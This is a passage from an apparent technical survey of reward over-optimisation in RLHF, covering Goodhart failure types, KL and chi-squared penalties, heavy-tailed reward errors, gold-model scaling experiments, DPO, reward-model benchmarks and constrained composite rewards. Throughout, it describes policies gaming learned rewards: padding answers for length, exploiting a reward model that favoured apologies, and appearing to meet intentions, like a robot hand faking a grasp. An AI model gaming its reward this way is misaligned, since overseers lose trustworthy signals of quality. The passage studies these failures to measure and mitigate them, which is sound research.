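With b = 1, responses at the true reward's peak are 5 standard deviations better and 5 standard deviations longer than at the start. After that the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward falls and is back to its starting value by 77 nats. Halving the credit for length makes the true reward peak later and twice as high.

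In the last row, the proxy measures quality perfectly and gives length zero weight. Responses still get longer, by 0.3t, because length correlates with quality. Giving a feature zero weight therefore does not necessarily keep it constant. In this example, keeping length constant would take a small negative weight, b = −0.3.

The starting correlations are high because typical responses have a length near zero on this scale, where the curve s² is flat. Extra length makes responses worse only after the policy has moved away from zero.

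These numbers are not forecasts. Best-of-n sampling would need about 600 million draws per prompt to reach 19.2 nats, and features are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far out. The peak's location also depends heavily on the invented penalty. Changing the penalty from 0.1s² to 0.5s² moves the peak for b = 1 to 0.77 nats and lowers the gain there to 0.5.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of failure "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It considers extremal failures harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example. If longer answers are always better within the training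 data, the reward model can learn to favour length without limit. They expect extremal effects to be the main cause of the falls they measured, though they did not test this separately.

### When the policy runs out of room

Even two linear rewards can stop rising together if the policy hits a limit, such as a probability reaching zero. Values under a normal distribution have no such limit.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The average reward is the dot product of these frequencies with the rewards. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and optimisation moves through it in directions that increase the reward.

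In the wool jumper example, a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle with one reply at each corner. With equal mixing weights, the proxy rewards are 2 for the full instructions, 3 for the curt reply and −2 for the ramble. The corresponding true rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The walk starts in the middle of the triangle, where each reply has probability one third.

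The steepest way up takes probability from the ramble and gives one part to the full instructions for every two parts to the curt reply. This raises the true reward from 1.33 to 1.89, at which point the ramble has disappeared and the walk has reached an edge of the triangle. The only remaining way to raise the proxy reward is to replace full instructions with the curt reply, so the true reward falls from 1.89 to 1. (The KL-penalised policies cut this corner, which is why their true reward peaked at only 1.67.)

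Karwowski and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When the angle between the two reward vectors is less than 90 degrees, the first straight stretch of the walk raises both rewards if it starts inside the polytope. The walk has to turn each time it meets a new face, and any turn can make the true reward fall. The risk is smaller at smaller angles. In the jumper example, the angle is 52 degrees.

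They also measured how often falls occur in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, where both rewards were fully known. Of 30,400 combinations of world, reward pair and settings, 19.3% showed a fall. The figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, and none of the policies was a language model, so it is weak evidence of how often RLHF goes wrong.

The geometry also suggests a stopping rule. Given an upper limit θ on the angle, optimisation stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the simulations, this rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

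The jumper example shows where the loss comes from, even when the developer knows the exact angle. Under equal weights, the rule stops the walk at a true reward of 1.89, the best point on the route. With the weight on brevity halved, the rule again stops the walk when the ramble disappears, at a true reward of 2.08. Continuing would lead to always giving full instructions, which is worth 3. The rule stops early because it has to be safe for every true reward within the permitted angle, including ones that nobody holds.

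### When large errors are not rare enough

A reward model's errors may also be "heavy-tailed", meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. City sizes and stock-market movements are heavy-tailed too.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error, and examines how the average goal changes as one selects candidates more strictly for high scores. If goal and error are both normal, the average goal keeps rising. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal rises and then levels off. If the goal is the same but the error follows a power law, the average goal rises and then falls back towards its starting value.

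Suppose a response scores 10, which could mean a quality of 0 with an error of 10 or a quality of 1 with an error of 9. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a high score is good evidence of quality. If errors instead follow a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of the error, an error of 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. A very high score then indicates a large error and gives almost no evidence of quality.

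El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for a bounded goal with power-law errors. If the correlation is ρ, selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. The threshold is about half of all candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty doesn't help against such errors. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They do this by producing responses that score above a very high threshold T with probability about 1/T. Suppose a fraction 1/T³ of the starting policy's responses score above T. Raising that fraction to 1/T raises the average score by about 1.5 for any large T. The KL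 divergence needed is 0.08 nats at T = 100 and only 0.013 at T = 1,000. With a normal distribution of the same variance, an equal gain would require at least 1.5 nats.

A policy this close to the starting one has nearly the same true reward, provided the true reward is not heavy-tailed. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They note that these policies are only one family with high proxy reward and that training might not find them.

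Optimisation works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The tilt e^((true + error)/β) then factors into e^(true/β) times e^(error/β), so optimisation affects the true reward as if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They state this for all light-tailed errors, which they define to include exponential ones, but the theorem needs a restriction for exponential errors because the objective has no finite maximum below a certain β.

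Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two real reward models are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of them, Starling 7B, also scored 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which would make them light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. If scores are normally distributed, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average by 5 standard deviations. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors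 are light-tailed.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but is large for mediocre responses and absent elsewhere. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, since only they can have large errors. The average quality approaches a limit instead of growing. (They give the limit as 0. It should be 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range, because even there a better response needs a smaller error.)

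A small change to their example makes average quality fall as selection on the reward gets stronger. Let quality be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the reward model be exact except on responses more than 1 standard deviation below average, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Average quality is about 1.5 among responses that score above 2, but about −1 among those that score above 4, which is well below the average for all responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme case, where the error's tail becomes heavier as the goal gets worse and the average value of the goal falls without limit.

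Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true reward is the most likely reason Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. They also say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### When the correlation itself changes

Dependence of this kind can hide behind a high correlation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part:

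reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature.

An example in the appendix has three possible responses and α = 0.6.

| Response | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and the average acceptability is 0.743. Gans shows that this average falls to 0.4 as β approaches zero, because response C has the highest reward. As β decreases, A first displaces B, and the average rises to about 0.86 when β is near 0.035. It drops below its starting value only when β is about 0.008, because C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's.

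The correlation starts high because it mostly reflects the difference between A and B, and response C is too rare to affect it much. Once B has nearly disappeared, the correlation is −1 because the reward ranks the two remaining responses, A and C, in the wrong order. The correlation therefore depends on both the reward and the policy, and it can reverse when the policy changes even if the reward stays the same.

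Gans derives the general case, in which the spurious part of the reward multiplies the weight on each level of acceptability, compared with optimising acceptability alone, by the average of e^((1−α)s/β) over responses at that level, where s is the spurious feature. If s has the same distribution at every level, this factor is constant and cancels, as in the independent case. If large values of s are most common among bad responses, the factor raises the relative weight of bad responses, and more so as β shrinks.

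*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its less strict test for hackable proxies on this kind of breakdown. In one of its examples, a traffic simulator, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated among human drivers. But when self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

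How much can one safely conclude from a correlation r at the start? Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their starting averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. A change of policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved: take the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, subtract 1, square the result and average over the starting policy. It follows that

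rise in true reward ≥ (rise in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this bound for reinforcement learning in general. In the jumper example, with equal mixing weights and rewards in their original units, it gives:

| Penalty β | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | at least +0.25 | +0.34 |
| 1 | 0.80 | at least +0.17 | +0.20 |
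| 0.5 | 1.37 | at least −0.10 | −0.09 |

The bound is nearly tight here because there are only three replies, but it can be very loose in other cases. For a normal distribution, χ² grows exponentially with KL, so in the quality-and-length example with b = 1 the bound stops guaranteeing improvement at about 0.9 nats, although the true reward stays above its starting value until 77 nats. A correlation of 0.8 measured at the start therefore guarantees very little about a policy that has moved far from its starting point, even if the true reward is still higher than it was at the start.

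Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising √χ² instead of KL. The two measures differ greatly when a rare response becomes common. Always giving Gans's response C makes it 50 times as common as before, which gives a KL of 3.9 nats (the logarithm of 50) but a χ² of 49.

The penalties were tested on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Without any penalty, training cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, training raised it to 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under χ². That difference is smaller than the spread across the five KL runs. The best settings were chosen by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do.

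### Selecting long answers or writing them

The calculations so far treat optimisation as selection. Best-of-n and the exact KL solution only change how often existing kinds of response appear, so favouring longer responses also favours the traits that usually accompany length. In the quality-and-length example, rewarding length therefore raises average quality by 0.3bt.

Gao and colleagues describe a case of "causal" Goodhart in which informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to give credit for length, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. A policy in training might then learn to lengthen its answers without adding information, such as by repeating itself. In the example with b = 1, suppose that the credit for length produces only padding. For the same changes in length, quality then rises by t instead of 1.3t, and the peak gain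 falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data, so their curves can't be used to distinguish the two.

The fourth type in the classification is "adversarial" Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-based models too weak to do this, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable models.

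### What comparisons leave undetermined

All these routes require the reward model to score some direction wrongly, which preference data often cannot prevent. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can identify only the directions along which paired responses differ. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, every weight on politeness fits the data equally well, and the final weight depends on where training started and on any regularisation.

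Directions with a little variation are almost as bad. When score differences are small, the standard error of a weight is roughly

2 / (√n × standard deviation of the differences),

where n is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is 2. An error of that size shifts the scores of typical training pairs by only 0.02, so no test on similar pairs would reveal it. But if the policy begins to produce responses that differ by 1 along this direction, the same error can turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 88%. This may be why Eldagla and colleagues' two half-datasets gave such different directions.

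A KL penalty gives some protection, because the policy moves by Σw/β and so moves little in directions where its own responses vary little. But if each pair consists of two independent draws from the starting policy, the reward model's weights are also less accurate in those directions, and the two effects cancel. With n pairs, each direction then adds about 2/n to the variance of the reward model's error, however little the responses vary along it. For 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, the total is 0.82. If the true scores have a variance of 1, the proxy's correlation with them is at best about 0.74 without regularisation, rising to about 0.96 with 100,000 pairs. These errors are regressional, and more data of the same kind reduces them.

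The cancellation fails when the training pairs vary less than the responses the policy later produces. This can happen if the pairs come from a different model, or if the two responses in each pair resemble each other in some respect. If the pairs' spread along a direction is a tenth of what independent draws would give, that direction contributes 100 times as much error.

Curvature in the true reward is even harder to learn from early data. In the quality-and-length example, people choose a response of average length over an equally good one that is 1 standard deviation longer only 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing this from chance takes about 1,600 such pairs. When the longer response is 5 standard deviations longer, people choose the average one 92% of the time. A few dozen pairs would be enough to detect this, but the starting policy writes a response that long only about 3 times in 10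 million.

Developers can collect those pairs later by asking for fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out that, if their fitted curves hold in every round, this should reduce the part of the loss they attribute to extremal effects and leave the regressional part unchanged.

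## How much over-optimisation of learned rewards has been measured?

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true reward at many points during optimisation. Human ratings are expensive, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that people cannot give numerical scores quickly enough to keep up with a training run. Researchers therefore usually replace people with a gold reward model, which labels the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and later scores the optimised policy's responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

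### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

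The average gold score R rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they found that these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises with distance, and β determines how quickly that rate declines. α and β play similar roles in the other formula, but that formula cannot hold very close to zero distance, because its slope becomes infinite there. Each combination of method and reward model has its own α and β.

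The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 (both invented), the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats because d is the square root of the KL divergence.

| d | KL (nats) | Draws per prompt, n | αd alone | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 3.2 | 0 |

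With these values, 22,000 draws give no better result than six. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

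A fixed weighted sum of reward heads is also a single reward, so it could have its own α and β. But Gao and colleagues did not vary mixing weights, so their results don't show how the weights would move the peak.

### What changed the peak and what did not

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model and describe the whole improvement as a fall in β.

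More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of data affects α and β.

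Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in a comparison of only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. But gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

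Gao and colleagues also tested PPO with KL penalties of various strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold.

On this evidence, a KL penalty can keep a policy near the peak if the developer knows where the peak is, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

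### Methods without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model, which might seem to leave nothing to over-optimise. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and works backwards from the policy to the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry penalty and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons. The policy then contains an "implicit" reward model.

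*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the Bradley-Terry penalty with other loss functions. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

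With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. *RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for a related method on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, again with GPT-4 as judge. It measures optimisation by the gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses instead of by KL.

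Rafailov and colleagues found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Their data therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new responses, so the fall needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point to how little the comparisons constrain the model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that start out equally likely. The dataset has one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. The loss is therefore the same whether A and B each have a probability of 50%, or each have 1% and C, which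 nobody has judged, has 98%.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for how far a policy should move from its starting point when its reward model has learned from M preference comparisons.

In their theory, each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to each prompt. The policy's gain then has two limits.

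The first limit comes from the divergence. A policy that moves K nats from its start can gain at most σ√(2K), the same gain the earlier linear calculation gives for a perfect proxy.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels reveal nothing about the rest. Even a policy that knew the exact rewards of the relevant ones could do no better than pick the best of them. The average gain from doing so is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Putting the limits together gives

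gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that a well-chosen dataset can come close to the upper bound. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, so the labels give their complete ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked relevant response that its KL budget allows. When data is the limiting factor and M is large, the result is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels leave the upper bound unchanged, and with enough comparisons the noise averages out.

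The law implies that K should grow with log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, where KL is roughly log n − 1, that means at most ten times as many draws.

It also implies sharply diminishing returns from adding comparisons. If we ignore p, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 11%, and going to 3 million raises it by another 9%.

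The 2022 and 2026 formulas both begin with a rise proportional to √KL, but they describe different things. The 2022 formulas describe how gold reward rises, peaks and then falls as a policy is optimised against a particular reward model, and their coefficients have to be refitted for a different amount of data. The 2026 law gives the highest gain that a given amount of data can support, and it does not include a decline. In the theory, the best possible proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels, and optimising harder against that proxy wastes effort but never lowers the expected gold reward. The expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy is worse than this, as trained reward models generally are. The law can therefore help estimate where to stop optimising, but not how much harm comes from going further.

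### Testing the 2026 law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

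They then fitted a + b√log M to these peaks, using ten values of M in each setting. With noiseless labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, both for all three proxy sizes and when they replaced best-of-n with the exact KL solution, approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it accounted for 95% to 96%.

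The tests rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which accounted for only 57% and 80% of the variation with the smallest proxy. They distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M with noiseless labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The choice makes little practical difference at this scale. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, their predictions for the total improvement at 30 million differ by only about 10%.

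The excellent fits test only how the law depends on the amount of data, because each point is already the best result over all values of n. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement could come from the greater variety of prompts, the larger number of comparisons, or both. An experiment that varied the two separately would show how much each contributes.

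The theory's fit is more impressive because some of its assumptions did not hold. In the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, gold scores were not normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad responses than good ones.

They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work. Their optimisation only selects among 8,192 existing responses, so it can't exceed about 9 nats or produce a kind of response missing from those draws. Reinforcement learning can do both, so the lack of tests with trained policies matters.

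### Do benchmark scores predict the result?

Optimising a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on judged pairs. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that this could work. Reward models with the same validation loss seemed about equally robust to best-of-n optimisation with n = 1,000, whatever their size and training data. But these reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model.

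Later studies found less evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which also used synthetic labels, found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the optimised policy's performance. Reward models with similar accuracy could over-optimise very differently. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to win rates under DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

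Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined what makes a benchmark a better predictor. They too found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimised policies, and they recommend three changes:

- The chosen and rejected responses should differ as little as possible apart from correctness.
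- Each test should compare many chosen and rejected responses, not one of each.
- The responses should come from a variety of models.

The first recommendation guards against spurious directions. If the correct answers in a benchmark are also longer or better formatted, a reward model can do well by rewarding length or formatting. The other two make the test more like optimisation, where a reward model has to rank many responses of unfamiliar kinds. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* applies similar ideas to mathematics. Scores on its benchmark, RewardMATH, correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on RewardBench correlated only weakly.

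Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robots, describes a visual reward model whose average accuracy masked its failures on the outcomes that optimisation amplifies. Gans's example had the same problem, because optimisation made a rare response common.

Kim and colleagues caution that benchmarks that correlated extremely well with the degree of over-optimisation correlated less well with some measures of final performance. One possible reason is that a reward model can resist exploitation without being useful. For example, a reward model that gave every response the same score would never cause over-optimisation, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

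In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) write that the gold standard is to do a full training run and test the resulting model, but that this is prohibitively expensive. They try to predict the result from two cheaper tasks, one based on a large set of human preferences and the other on answers that can be checked for correctness.

### A reward model that favoured apologies

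A curve of gold scores doesn't show how the policy raised its proxy reward. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a case from January 2026 in which their reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy came to exploit this persistently, and training collapsed.

The apology was a spurious direction. Huang and colleagues do not explain how the reward model acquired it. One plausible source is preference data that ranked polite refusals above harmful answers, so that "I'm sorry" often appeared in the chosen response. An apology would then be a reasonable sign of a good response to a request for help with a crime, but not to a request for a recipe.

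The case is a single illustration in an appendix, without figures for how often the policy apologised, how far the rewards rose or when training failed. It shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

Huang and colleagues studied hacked responses in general. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, then compared the policy's internal features for these responses. Average similarity was 0.67 among the hacked responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. Hacked responses may therefore be detectable from these features, at least once somebody has identified examples.

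Their remedy feeds these features into the reward model and updates part of that model during training. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged chat test, from 30.2% to 38.2%. They did not measure a gold-score curve, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from less over-optimisation rather than from a reward model that was better to begin with.

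### A gold reward model is not a person

The main objection to the gold-model design is that it measures how far one model's scores differ from another's. For example, Gao and colleagues asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy to choose the best of n answers.

| Draws, n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
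| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge. The proxy selects that answer at n = 10 but no longer does by n = 30. The gold score correctly falls at that point, but the final answer, a pothole, gets a higher gold score than the sponge, a ranking most people would disagree with.

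Random mistakes like this one mostly average out over many questions, but errors shared by the gold model and the proxy do not. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another, so results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones. Both of their models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels, so it was also trained to reproduce any bias in the gold model.

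A shared bias can put the peak in the wrong place. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 147 draws. If the gold model over-rewards length by 0.3 points per unit of d, the true α is 0.5, and the true reward peaks at about 12 draws with a gain of 0.31. An experimenter who trusted the gold curve would optimise too far, to 147 draws, where the true gain is 0.2, and would overestimate that gain fourfold.

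Gold scores can also overstate over-optimisation. Heavily optimised responses may be as unlike the gold model's training data as the proxy's, so part of a measured fall in gold score could be error in the gold model.

Even a gold model that reproduced every human label would also reproduce the errors in those labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose responses that only appear to match their intentions, and they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A policy that got better at appearing to match people's intentions would keep gaining gold reward while the true reward fell.

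A single gold model represents only one set of preferences, which is a further problem when the learned reward mixes several. If optimisation pleases most users but makes the answers worse for a minority, the average gold score can rise throughout. Measuring the minority's loss would require a separate judge for each group or preference.

Other kinds of judge provide a partial check on results from gold reward models. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in GPT-4's verdicts, so the pattern is not peculiar to gold reward models. However, Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking notes that a reward based on an AI judge's verdicts inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also tracks how often optimised policies give the correct answer, a check that needs no judge's opinion but is not available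 for tact or helpfulness.

The fitted curves from 2022, 2024 and 2026 all rest on judgements made by models. Rafailov and colleagues cite user studies in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, in which people judged over-optimised policies.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* uses GPT-4o to compare pairs of responses from the policy saved at different stages of training, then converts the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Human judges could make the same comparisons after training, without having to keep pace with it. A few thousand judgements would show whether people's preferences peak at the same point in training as the gold score.

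## How far can each component be pushed, and can limits hold it there?

Each component of a composite reward may stop being a useful guide at a different score, so there may be several such scores to find instead of one. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed was the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

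The experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. The reward had two components. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, scores how closely a line matches the one in the transcript, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns the line the same purpose as the transcript's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. Neither component was learned from human preferences.

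The stand-in for the true reward was an average of six other automatic metrics, three for closeness to the transcript's wording and three for length and variety of language. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose these to get a measure that would rise and then fall as each component increased, not to model human preferences. The experiment therefore can't show how common over-optimisation is in composite rewards, but it can show whether limits help when it happens.

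### Finding the proxy points

A component's proxy point is the value beyond which raising it lowers the true reward. To find the two proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained the policy on one component at a time, using PPO without a KL penalty and five runs for each. For each component, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they took the component's value at the peak as its proxy point.

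They then plotted the evaluation scores from all ten runs against both components and fitted a smooth surface. The surface's highest point differed from the separate proxy points. The thresholds in their main experiments were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. This joint optimum is predicted from the fitted surface, and none of the runs had reached it.

Training on one component alone can give the wrong threshold for it, because the training can also change the other components. Suppose that components A and B both start at 0, and that the true reward is highest when both equal 4 and falls with the square of each one's distance from 4. The correct threshold for A is then 4, whatever the value of B. If training on A leaves B at 0, the true reward peaks when A reaches 4. If B rises half as fast as A, the peak comes when A is 4.8, because the benefit of raising B outweighs the harm of pushing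 A slightly too far. If B falls half as fast as A rises, the peak comes when A is only 1.6.

Thresholds from the joint surface also worked better in later training than the separate ones.

### Letting the mixing weights change

With the proxy points in hand, Moskovitz and colleagues turned training into a constrained problem. The policy should stay as close as possible to its starting point while each component's average score v_i equals its proxy point θ_i. The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

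−KL(π ∥ π_ref) + Σ ξ_i (v_i − θ_i).

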